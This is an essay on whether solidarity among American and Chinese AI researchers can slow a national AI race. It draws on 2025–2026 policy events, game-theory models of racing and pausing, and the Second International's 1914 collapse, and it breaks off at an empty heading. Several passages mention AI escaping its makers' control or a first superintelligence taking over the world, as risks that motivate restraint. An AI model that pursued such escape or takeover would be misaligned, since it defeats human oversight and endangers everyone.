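# Can cross-border solidarity among AI researchers restrain a national AI race?

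## What an AI race is and how researchers might restrain it

An AI race is a contest between countries to build or spread the most capable artificial intelligence before a rival does. In practice, the phrase refers to the United States and China, whose companies make the leading models. Many researchers on both sides say they worry about the safety of what they are building, while their governments treat the same work as a source of national power. The question is whether the researchers' shared concern could slow the contest, or at least make it less dangerous.

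Cross-border solidarity here means that researchers in rival countries keep a shared commitment even when their own governments or employers want them to drop it. Restraint means a change in what a state or company builds, how fast it builds it, or what safeguards it uses, so even a widely signed declaration does not count on its own.

Part of the contest is ordinary commerce, and the rest concerns machines that do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence would go far beyond that. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* why this prospect worries states. If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, a small lead could quickly become decisive, and some writers think the first state to reach superintelligence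 could take over the world. Each government therefore has a reason to hurry even if its rival means no harm, because it cannot be sure of its rival's intentions. International relations theorists call this a security dilemma.

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in such a race. A country may lose it. A country may also stumble into war, since automated weapons leave less time to decide in a crisis and a state that fears falling behind may strike early. Finally, people may lose control of the AI because everyone has cut corners on safety to stay ahead. This last danger is new compared with older arms races, and it gives researchers on opposite sides a selfish reason to act together, because a system that escapes its makers' control threatens their own country too.

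### The race in the governments' words and acts

Race framing is the description of AI as a contest between nations that one side must win. The American government uses it openly. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, opens with the statement that America is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Its measures include lighter regulation, more data centres and power supply, exports of American AI to allies, tighter controls on chip exports, and an effort to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The Hill reported that officials compared the contest to the space race, and Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, noted that they treated AI dominance as a foundation of national security. The plan also lists research on interpreting and controlling AI and government evaluation of the most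 capable models, but it presents this safety work as part of winning the race.

The language had not softened a year later. In June 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The next day a reporter asked President Trump about the idea. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), Trump accepted that some guardrails were possible, blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings, and said the United States was leading China and should stay ahead, "because whoever wins AI wins".

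American officials compete for customers as well. In a cable dated 16 July 2026, seen by Reuters and reported by The Jerusalem Post, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats around the world to promote American AI as the best available, describe attempts to build rival systems from the ground up as a waste of time and resources, and push back against talk of an American "kill switch". The administration had prompted that talk on 12 June by barring foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models on national security grounds, and Anthropic had suspended access to them everywhere. The administration lifted the ban later that month, but by then European politicians had become wary of relying on American technology. Much of the cable was therefore a response to friendly countries. A government that wants global dominance in AI has to consider whether its allies will buy its technology,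 as well as what its rival is developing.

On the date of the cable, ministers and envoys in Shanghai signed the agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China had proposed and now hosts. It had 29 founding members, and its stated purpose was international cooperation, global governance and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI for all humanity, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with 12 Asian and 10 African countries. No major Western democracy joined. By November there were 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026),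 and China had become the first to approve the agreement at home.

President Xi Jinping presented the new body at the World AI Conference the following day. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes over five years, objected to applying national security too broadly to AI, and called for measures to keep AI under human control and "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati, a China specialist writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, identified this as Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. But she doubted that China's leaders mean the same thing by it as Western safety researchers do. "Control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, or to a preference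 for domestic technology.

Xi did not say that China must win, so none of this is race framing in the strict sense, but it is still competition. Kendra Schaefer, another of the DigiChina contributors, read WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese AI. American commentators have also treated AI diplomacy as competition. When ministers of the G20 countries, including China, agreed a statement on emerging technologies in September 2026, the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presented it as the beginning of Trump's answer to WAICO.

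The term "AI race" covers two contests. One is for markets, standards and influence, and the American and Chinese governments are plainly both in it. The other is for superintelligence, and the evidence that China has joined it is thinner. Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent" on that race, whereas in 2024 a US congressional commission had already recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The researchers' safety worries mostly concern the second contest. The two countries could compete to sell AI to Indonesia for decades and still accept strict limits on the most powerful systems.

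### Who the researchers are

Most of the people who might restrain the race from inside work for employers that want to win it. Those with the most direct influence work at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models of their time. OpenAI and Anthropic are examples in the United States, and their Chinese challengers include Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. Academics train the next generation of researchers and advise governments, but few universities could pay for the computing that a frontier model needs. Others work in government and military laboratories, where secrecy rules give them little opportunity to speak publicly or meet foreign colleagues.

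Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, defined the AI community more broadly in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). He included graduate students, campaigners and some other technology workers, and observed that almost all members are employees rather than owners. The study concentrated on companies and universities in the United States and Europe. It largely left out Chinese researchers and the staff of state laboratories, which matters a good deal for any argument about solidarity across the Pacific.

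Belfield found estimates of the world's AI talent ranging from 22,400 to 300,000, so wide a range that the counters must have defined "talent" differently. Those estimates date from 2017 and 2019 and cover the whole field, not only its frontier. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading companies signed a petition asking the American government to help pace AI development, as Hajdari (2026) reported in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*. That gives a rough minimum for the number of frontier staff. Even if the true number is several times higher, the group is small by the standards of any industry that governments call strategic.

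### Refusal, persuasion and contact

AI researchers acting together across borders could try to restrain a race in three ways. They can refuse work through resignations, strikes, boycotts or pledges. They can persuade their own governments or employers to change their aims. They can also stay in contact with researchers on the rival side, so that each side knows what the other fears and would accept.

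Belfield explained the AI community's early successes with two bodies of theory, which fit these routes fairly well. The theory of worker organising and bargaining covers refusal. Workers who object to something can leave, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Voice is more effective when workers can credibly threaten to leave. Bargaining power, on the definition Belfield adopts, is the ability to impose losses on the other side for failing to agree, while avoiding or absorbing one's own.

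In 2020 most of the factors behind that power favoured AI staff. Their skills were scarce, and specialists with little industry experience could earn \$300,000 to \$500,000 a year. Employers could not keep operating with only a few staff. Large technology companies also had reputations to protect because they sold to the public. Staff had shown some willingness to act. In a small British survey, 16% of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers in general. However, the structure of bargaining favoured employers, because few technology workers had a union and many had signed non-disclosure agreements that bound them even after they left.

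The best-known use of this power came in 2018, when Google let a Pentagon contract lapse after thousands of its staff protested. A smaller case that year was closer to cross-border solidarity. Fifty researchers pledged to boycott the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology over a centre it ran with an arms company, and the institute soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons. The signatories gave up little by joining the boycott, and South Korea was not a rival of most of their governments.

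In an appendix, Belfield adds the idea of a veto player, someone whose agreement is needed for any change. American officials and company managers seem to have thought they could settle military AI between themselves, then discovered that the staff had to agree as well. Because a veto protects the status quo, refusal is better at blocking a new project than at stopping one already under way. Staff who want to slow a race already at full speed therefore need more than a veto.

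AI researchers' leverage depended on their scarcity, which may be declining. Belfield expected the supply of trained people to grow and was unsure whether demand would keep pace. Since then, AI coding agents have become another substitute for scarce engineers, and Rendall and colleagues describe their role in AI engineering as already "crucial". An employer who can replace some departing engineers with software loses less when they leave. But if software does the routine work, the few people who choose the research directions may become harder to replace. Either way, threatening to leave gives the ordinary engineer less leverage than it did in 2020.

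The theory of epistemic communities covers persuasion. An epistemic community is a network of experts whose advice governments use and who agree on what causes what, what counts as evidence, and what policy should achieve. Belfield takes from the political scientist Mai'a Cross five conditions under which such a network tends to persuade: the issue is uncertain and politically salient; the experts can reach and understand decision-makers; there are respected data, and the experts' goals are compatible with the norms of existing institutions; the experts get involved early, or while the matter is still technical; and they are more credible and more united than their opponents.

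Belfield judged that AI researchers met these conditions reasonably well in 2020, but expected their opportunity to shrink as the terms of debate became fixed and the subject became more political. That forecast has held up. By September 2026 the president was attributing warnings about AI to hostile forces, and both parties in Congress were arguing over what to do. Researchers still have access to top decision-makers, but they no longer enter the debate early or have it to themselves.

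Belfield's scheme doesn't treat contact between researchers in rival countries as a separate category, though epistemic communities can cross borders. Experts who share an understanding of a danger can give both governments the same advice, as American and Soviet specialists did before the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Such experts usually meet in Track 2 dialogues, which are unofficial meetings between experts from rival countries, often held with their governments' knowledge. Contact can restrain a race only if what researchers learn from each other reaches decision-makers, whether through the researchers' own advice at home or through an official channel such as the AI dialogue that the American and Chinese governments have begun to set up.

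### Four views of what researchers can and should do

The most confident view is that researchers have leverage and can use it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told an interviewer in 2019 that the best thing AI researchers could do was to "vote with their feet", because they were scarce and each therefore had a lot of power. Belfield's list of successes partly supports this. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, hopes that people in China who face the same problems will reach the same conclusion, in which case some form of "mutual slowing" should be easy to agree on. But moving from a careless company to a careful one in the same country rewards the careful one without reducing the country's talent, so the national race continues. Leaving restrains a nation only if those who leave stop doing frontier work, or if the threat of their departure changes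 what their employers do.

Others think researchers restrain a race mainly by advising governments and staying in touch with one another. Xiaomeng Lu writes in the DigiChina forum that AI safety is a rare subject on which the United States and China may be starting to want the same things. If so, experts who can specify those shared goals will be useful to both governments. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to pursue safety both alone and in cooperation, and to avoid provoking a race that China may not yet be running.

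The boldest proposal of this kind comes from Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. They argue that neither country will give up advanced AI, because that would also mean giving up new medicines and economic growth, whereas nuclear disarmament frees money for other uses. But a model is computer code, which costs almost nothing to copy. If the leading country shared its best model, the other would catch up at once and neither would gain a decisive advantage. Neither could trust the other to do this, however, since either could share a second-rate model and hide its best one. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose merging a leading American company with a leading Chinese one, recruiting the best researchers from both countries, and putting both governments' AI investment into the joint laboratory. As long as the laboratory stayed ahead of everyone else, each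 country could be confident that it was at the frontier, and the laboratory could take more care over safety than two racing rivals would.

Researchers are essential to this plan, and their habit of sharing ideas, which companies treat as leaking, would help it. But they cannot start it, because two governments would have to fund the laboratory, share its computing power roughly equally, and believe that no better model was being built in secret elsewhere. Governments that trusted each other that much would already have gone a long way towards ending the race.

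Sceptics expect national loyalty and employers to prevail over cross-border solidarity. Belfield cites two of them, Matthijs Maas and Kenneth Payne, who doubted that experts on military AI were united enough to do what nuclear specialists had done for arms control. A broader reason for doubt is that many commitments to restraint carry a national-defence exception, meaning that people believe the commitment lapses when their own country is under threat. Describing AI development as a race can easily trigger this exception because it presents the threat as permanent. Even an American researcher who completely trusts a colleague in Beijing may not know what the Chinese government will do with that colleague's work.

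Employers need no such argument, because they control the contracts, the pay and the computers. They are also under pressure as the gap between the two countries closes. Hajdari cites a Stanford index in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026, and remarks that a country that is catching up does not typically agree to slow down. Belfield replied to the sceptics that researchers had at least put autonomous weapons on the international agenda and complicated the American military's relations with technology companies. Researchers did achieve both, but these effects fall well short of restraining a national programme.

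The fourth view is that researchers should not try to restrain the race. The most common argument is that if conscientious Americans paused, less scrupulous rivals would take the lead and develop the same technology. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, wants "some guardrails", but warned in September 2026 that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security. There is some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Industry observers told Euronews that many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on raw capability. Yet Chinese companies must also pass government safety and content reviews before they release a model, a stricter rule than the voluntary testing that Trump asked of American companies in June 2026.

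There are two replies to this argument. First, Coxon asks both sides to slow down, so a warning against one-sided slowing does not count against the proposal unless one also believes that China would never agree or would cheat. Second, if Rendall and colleagues are right about loss of control, it matters less which country has the technology, because neither could control it. The disagreement therefore depends on whether a Chinese lead or an uncontrollable system seems the greater danger.

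The other form of the objection is about legitimacy, since nobody elected the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic. If a few thousand well-paid specialists can stop a programme that voters' representatives have chosen, a private group has taken over a public decision, and the next group to do so may have worse motives. This is a serious argument against refusal on a scale that amounts to a veto. It is a much weaker argument against persuasion, which leaves the decision with the government; the employees who signed the July 2026 petition were asking their government to act. Even against refusal, the argument has limits, because a free society does not usually oblige people to build things that they think are dangerous. In China, where voters cannot remove the government, the argument would need a different basis.

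### What would have to be true

Solidarity can restrain the race only if three conditions hold together. One is that researchers keep their commitment even when a government invokes national defence or an employer threatens their careers. Promises made in a calm year are weak evidence that they will, so the useful evidence comes from moments of pressure.

The commitment also needs leverage, which means that the researchers must be hard to replace or a decision-maker must listen to them. Having this leverage can make it harder to stay in contact with the other side. The people closest to the most advanced systems have the most to withhold and the best access to officials, but they are also the first people a worried government will forbid to talk to foreigners.

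Finally, solidarity has to work on both sides. The methods can differ, so American staff might sign petitions while Chinese scientists privately advise ministries. But each group has to change what its own country builds, and the other side has to be able to see the change. Otherwise the more outspoken researchers slow only their own country, and Johnson's warning about losing the lead comes true.

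## What game theory predicts about promises kept across borders

Researchers who promise to hold back from dangerous work have to guess whether their colleagues in the rival country will do the same. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can show when such a promise is worth keeping and what a government would have to change to make researchers drop it.

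### When a promise is worth keeping

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the game in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately, and each can shorten his own sentence by betraying the other. Both talk, so they spend longer in prison than if both had stayed silent. Trust would not change this, because a suspect who is certain his partner will stay silent still gains by talking.

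In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, a player who expects the other to cooperate prefers to cooperate too. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who is sure of his partner hunts the stag, while one who has doubts goes after a rabbit. Hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both Nash equilibria, meaning neither hunter can gain by changing his choice alone. Which one happens depends on what each hunter expects the other to do.

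The two games differ in what a player would do if certain that the other side would keep its word. The companies face a prisoner's dilemma only if each would still race when sure that all the others had slowed. In July 2026 Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described their position as a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because any company or country that slowed alone risked defeat. Company leaders who call for a coordinated slowdown make the same point, but slowing alone hurts a player in both games, so that risk doesn't show which game the companies are in.

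How much contact between American and Chinese scientists can achieve depends on which game they are in. In an assurance game, they only need to convince each other that they will keep a pledge. In a prisoner's dilemma, they also need a way to punish cheating or change the rewards. Researchers who fear the technology itself plausibly face an assurance game with one another, since someone who doesn't want a dangerous system built gains little from being the only one to build it. Their employers may not face the same game, because a company that alone built the system could take the whole market.

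Suppose American and Chinese researchers have each promised not to do a certain kind of work. The table gives the value of each outcome to the Americans, and the values for the Chinese researchers are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Chinese researchers keep the promise | Chinese researchers drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Americans keep it | 3 | 0 |
| Americans drop it | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the probability the Americans assign to the Chinese researchers keeping their promise. For the Americans, keeping their own promise is then worth 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p on average, and dropping it is worth 2p + 1(1 − p) = p + 1. Keeping it is at least as good as dropping it if 3p ≥ p + 1, which means p ≥ 1/2. If dropping the promise while the Chinese researchers kept theirs were worth 4 instead of 2, dropping it would be worth 3p + 1 on average, which always exceeds 3p, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

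Now suppose the American government adopts race framing. Researchers who keep the promise while the Chinese drop theirs now lose more than an opportunity, because their compatriots will accuse them of helping a rival win. If that lowers the value of keeping alone from 0 to −3, keeping is worth 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3. Keeping is at least as good as dropping only if 6p − 3 ≥ p + 1, which means p ≥ 4/5. The researchers are as worried about the technology as before, but they now need much more confidence in their colleagues. Someone who has no idea what the other side will do, and gives it even odds, would have been indifferent before and will now drop the promise.

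Race framing can also lower p itself. American researchers may expect their government's language to frighten Chinese researchers, and so become less confident that those researchers will keep their word. Rendall and colleagues want Washington to avoid provoking a race partly because they fear a similar effect among states.

One experiment suggests that people respond to how a race is going as well as to its dangers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and brought higher immediate rewards, but built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Participants chose it more often when they were falling behind and after their opponent had chosen it. Both factors mattered more than their attitudes to risk.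 The analyses were exploratory, and each player's risk was private, whereas everyone would share the consequences of an uncontrolled AI. Still, telling people they are behind may change their behaviour even if their view of the dangers stays the same.

### From a kept promise to a restrained government

Suppose each research community has a 0.8 probability of keeping its promise and, if it does, a 0.3 probability of restraining its government. Each government is then restrained with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and both are with probability 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.0576, or about 6%. The probability that exactly one is restrained is 2 × 0.24 × 0.76, or about 36%. One-sided restraint, which critics of a slowdown fear, is therefore about six times as likely as mutual restraint.

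In this example, keeping promises more reliably would not help much. If both communities always kept their promises, the figure would rise only to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Doubling their influence over their governments, from 0.3 to 0.6, would raise the figure to 23%.

The calculation assumes that what happens in one country has no effect on the other, which is unlikely. Contact might lead the two communities to stand firm or give way together, but that alone adds little, since both would still have to persuade their governments separately (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 is about 7%). A treaty could do much more by making each government's restraint depend on the other's. If one government's restraint always led its rival to do the same, success in either country would be enough, and both would be restrained 42% of the time. But if one government sees its rival's restraint as a chance to get ahead, the probability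 of mutual restraint falls below 6%.

### Which game the governments face

Researchers may face an assurance game with one another while their governments face a prisoner's dilemma. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out which conditions produce each game. In their model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c to account for the added risk of catastrophe.

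Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and a shared loss of c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger and an assurance game if the loss is larger. For example, with A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, so a shared loss above 2 makes mutual caution stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, however large the loss, because once its rival has accelerated, a country that holds back doesn't remove the risk and only lowers its own chance of winning.

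The model depends on both countries seeing the same risks and rewards. At first, each country chooses only once, but Abraham and colleagues then let them choose repeatedly until one develops AGI. Repetition can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each country can threaten to race from then on if the other cheats. The threat weakens when AGI may arrive soon, because the race could end before the punishment starts.

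*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a rule for when a country whose rival has paused does better to pause too than to build a superintelligence. The rule counts a mutual pause as zero, winning as a gain of W and catastrophe as a loss of D. If building leads to catastrophe with probability q, its expected value is (1 − q)W − qD, so pausing is better once q exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equal. One reader objected that a leader who hopes superintelligence will end ageing may value winning very highly, which would raise the threshold. The rule also shows only that an agreement could be stable, and each country still has to verify that the other has paused.

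Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from premises that supporters of a race accept. They argue that if superintelligence would bring decisive military advantage and states put survival first, racing risks war, loss of control and the undermining of liberal democracy. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that cooperation could become possible when a model of the race includes accumulating dangers. All of these results depend on governments' beliefs about how dangerous the technology is, and researchers can try to influence those beliefs.

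### How much rivals should know about each other

An earlier model, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), gives a less encouraging account of contact. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. Each team values building a successful AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

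When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety slightly improves a team's chance of beating a rival it dislikes, but makes disaster more likely if it wins. These effects balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, e is how much they dislike a rival winning, and µ is how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If the formula gives more than 1, teams are completely safe. When e and µ are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%.

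If the two teams know their own capabilities, or both teams', the risk rises from 50% to 67%. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a clear reason to cut corners. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. Halving it to 0.5 removes the risk when neither team knows any capabilities, and cuts it from 67% to 42% when both teams' capabilities are known to all. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Scientific contact can therefore lower enmity while also spreading the knowledge that makes a close race more dangerous.

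*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that continually choose how fast to improve their AI. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and danger begins when the best model gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is high, keeping pace with safety knowledge is an equilibrium, but racing at full speed forever is not. In between, both are equilibria. In one example from this middle range, a company that slows temporarily while its rival keeps racing earns only about 1.5% less than it would by racing, but that loss is enough to keep both racing.

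Secrecy makes pacing harder because a company that hides its newest models can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. At some levels of danger, pacing survives only if the delay between developing a model and revealing it is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh study profit-seeking companies, but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

The models reach different conclusions because teams and companies can use information differently in them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so they can use knowledge of a rival's strength only to adjust how much risk they take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond when a rival speeds up, and the expectation of a response discourages cheating. Researchers who meet across the Pacific would therefore do more good by showing that each side is keeping an agreement than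 by comparing progress. It may be hard to show this without revealing progress, since proof that a laboratory has no secret model also reveals a good deal about what it does have.

Neither model represents researchers separately from the team or company they work for. Researchers might be less hostile to foreign colleagues than their managers are, or might refuse to work below a certain safety standard. If only one team's researchers refused, a less careful rival would be more likely to win, though it would also be under less pressure to hurry.

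### A moratorium out of self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked whether two selfish states could both prefer a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, each state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys, while a pausing state's AI is completely safe. The result depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the route to superintelligence is, and how bad it would be to lose control. Catastrophe in this model can be far worse than defeat, whereas Armstrong and colleagues treated it as no worse than a hated rival's victory.

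Four situations can follow. In "Preemption" both states race. In "Trust" they face an assurance game, so both will pause if each believes the other will. In "Safe Harmony" the danger is so great that each would pause even if the other raced. In "Subversion" a state with a large lead pauses while its weaker rival races to overtake it.

For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that Trust begins when a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and Safe Harmony begins at about 8.9 times. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, these thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about the technology also lowers them, because cutting corners is then less likely to secure victory.

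In the model's formulas, when both states "pause", one still wins the race, but without any risk of catastrophe. This is closer to an agreement to proceed safely than to a ban, and it makes pausing look like a smaller sacrifice than a long halt with no prize at the end.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived danger is rising, which would bring a moratorium closer. Their evidence includes open letters, polls of Americans, and the safety institutes that governments created in 2023 and 2024. Most of it predates the Trump administration's promise of global dominance, and it shows little about how Chinese leaders see the danger. A moratorium requires both governments to be worried enough. If American researchers convinced Washington that a catastrophe would be five times as bad as winning would be good, while Beijing weighed the two equally, then in an even contest China would race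 whatever the United States did, and the United States would race in response.

Researchers could change these perceptions, but they make no choices in the model. The paper acknowledges that it treats each state as a single actor and leaves out the "nested games" within each state.

### Researchers at the domestic table

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) analyzes those domestic contests by describing international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with legislators, agencies and interest groups at another. In Putnam's terms, a leader's win-set is the set of agreements that the domestic audience would accept. Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

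Acceptance need not involve a vote. If trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has negotiated, Putnam counts that as a failure to ratify it. If AI staff used the veto that Belfield believed they had, that would count too. The idea also applies outside democracies. The Japanese military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty in 1930, and Chinese scientists and ministries could similarly affect what their government can promise.

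Putnam also distinguishes cheating from involuntary defection, in which a negotiator means to keep a promise but cannot get it accepted at home. The prisoner's dilemma concerns only deliberate cheating. For researchers, involuntary defection may be the greater problem. A scientist in Beijing or San Francisco can sincerely promise to refuse certain work, and the employer can still give it to someone else.

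The most hopeful part of the theory comes from the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise to world levels. In each country, a powerful minority of officials already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but could not get it adopted without foreign pressure. American negotiators even invited their counterparts to press harder. AI researchers who favour restraint could similarly gain influence at home if the rival government also asked for restraint.

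A leader whose public will accept many different deals is easier to pressure in negotiations. If American researchers make restraint popular while Chinese researchers stay quiet, the US government may have to concede more.

### What the models cannot settle

The payoffs and the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 in the worked example are invented. Changing them changes the answer, so the 6% result is not a forecast of what AI researchers will achieve. The models are more useful for identifying which facts matter. For instance, they show that a shared fear of catastrophe can support an agreement without guaranteeing one, and that loyal researchers achieve little if they have little influence.

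When both cooperation and racing are stable, the mathematics alone cannot show which will happen, because that depends on habits, friendships and whom people believe in a crisis. The models also cannot show how much a threat to their country would change what researchers value, and such a change could turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Evidence on this comes from past crises, including the collapse of the socialist parties' anti-war pledges in 1914, which the political scientist Francisco Herreros has examined using game theory.

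## Socialist parties and trade unions: the failure of 1914 and the refusals of 1920

Before the First World War, socialists in rival countries promised one another that they would try to stop their governments from fighting. The Second International, their federation of socialist and labour parties, began in Paris in 1889 and by 1912 had members all over Europe and in the United States, Canada and Japan. According to Haupt's *Socialism and the Great War* (1972), its leaders believed they could mobilise five million organised workers for peace. Supporters put it forward for the Nobel Peace Prize in 1913. On 4 August 1914 its two strongest parties, the German and the French, voted to fund a war against each other.

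The International could not order its member parties to act on its resolutions. It held a congress every few years. Between congresses, the parties kept in touch through the International Socialist Bureau, a committee of delegates from each country with a small office in Brussels.

### The origin of the national-defence exception

The national-defence exception is older than the Second International. In 1868 its predecessor, the First International, called on workers to strike if their country declared war, without distinguishing between attack and defence. Karl Marx privately dismissed the idea as "Belgian stupidity" because he thought the workers were too poorly organised to carry it out.

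The promise failed two years later, when France under Napoleon III went to war with Prussia, as Braunthal (1967) describes in *The International and the War*. Two socialist deputies in the North German parliament, Wilhelm Liebknecht and August Bebel, refused to support the war credits, the borrowing that parliament had to approve to pay for the fighting. But most German socialists supported national defence, and the First International's leadership, in an address that Marx wrote, accepted that Germany was fighting a defensive war. Then Napoleon fell, and Prussia fought on to take Alsace and Lorraine. German socialists now opposed the war credits, while French socialists supported the defence of the new republic with the approval of the International, which had accepted a defensive case for each side within a few weeks.

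German socialists saw Russia as the greatest threat and the stronghold of European despotism. Bebel told his party in 1891 that it would resist if Russia attacked. The Dutch socialist Domela Nieuwenhuis replied that the distinction between aggressive and defensive wars was chauvinist, and he asked the International to answer any declaration of war with a general strike. The congresses of 1891 and 1893 both rejected his proposal. Georgi Plekhanov, a Russian delegate, argued in 1893 that a strike would work best where the labour movement was strongest, so it would disarm western Europe and leave it exposed to the tsar's army. American politicians now make much the same objection to a one-sided slowdown in AI.

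### What the parties promised at Stuttgart

In August 1907, 884 delegates from 25 countries met in Stuttgart to decide what socialists should do about war. *Stuttgart Congress, August 18–24, 1907* summarises the four drafts they considered. Bebel, for the German Social Democrats, condemned militarism but named no specific action. Jean Jaurès and Édouard Vaillant, for the majority of the French party, wanted to use every means up to a general strike and an armed uprising. Gustave Hervé, also French, wanted insurrection and military disobedience against any war, whoever started it. Jules Guesde, for the French minority, thought special anti-war measures would distract from the struggle for socialism, which he saw as the only way to end war.

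The main argument was between Bebel and Jaurès. Jaurès attacked the idea that socialists could do little because capitalism made war inevitable. He said that capitalism also tended to lengthen the working day, yet socialists still fought for an eight-hour day, with some success. Bebel replied that Germany would call up six million men on the day war broke out, two million of them Social Democrats, and asked where the strikers would come from. The conscripts' families would be in distress, food imports would stop and factories would close. He called the French plan "impossible and undiscussible" in German conditions and warned that some methods could destroy the party.

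A sub-committee drafted a resolution that everyone could accept. If war threatened, the workers and their deputies in the countries concerned would do all they could to prevent it, using "the means that appear to them the most effective", which would vary with political conditions. If war came anyway, they would work to end it quickly and use the crisis to hasten the fall of capitalism, a commitment that Rosa Luxemburg, Vladimir Lenin and Julius Martov had written into the text. The congress passed the resolution unanimously, to long applause.

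The French could tell their members that "means" included the general strike, while the Germans could tell theirs that nobody had committed them to one. The resolution didn't say how to decide who the aggressor was, what the parties should do first, or how one party could find out whether the other had done it. Jaurès, with Bebel's support, had suggested identifying the aggressor by its response to arbitration. Workers should resist any government that refused to submit its dispute to arbitration, and support one that was attacked despite being willing to do so. The final text expressed only general confidence that arbitration would spread. Jaurès's test would have counted against Austria in 1914, since Serbia offered to take part of their dispute to the international tribunal at The Hague.

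At the Copenhagen congress of 1910, Vaillant and the British Labour leader Keir Hardie tried to make the pledge more specific. They proposed strikes in arms, mining and transport, industries that a war would depend on. The commission rejected this by 119 votes to 58, after a German delegate warned that it would lead to the destruction of his party's organisation. The full congress put off further discussion until its next meeting, due in Vienna in 1913. The Bureau later moved that meeting to August 1914.

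### From the ultimatum to the vote

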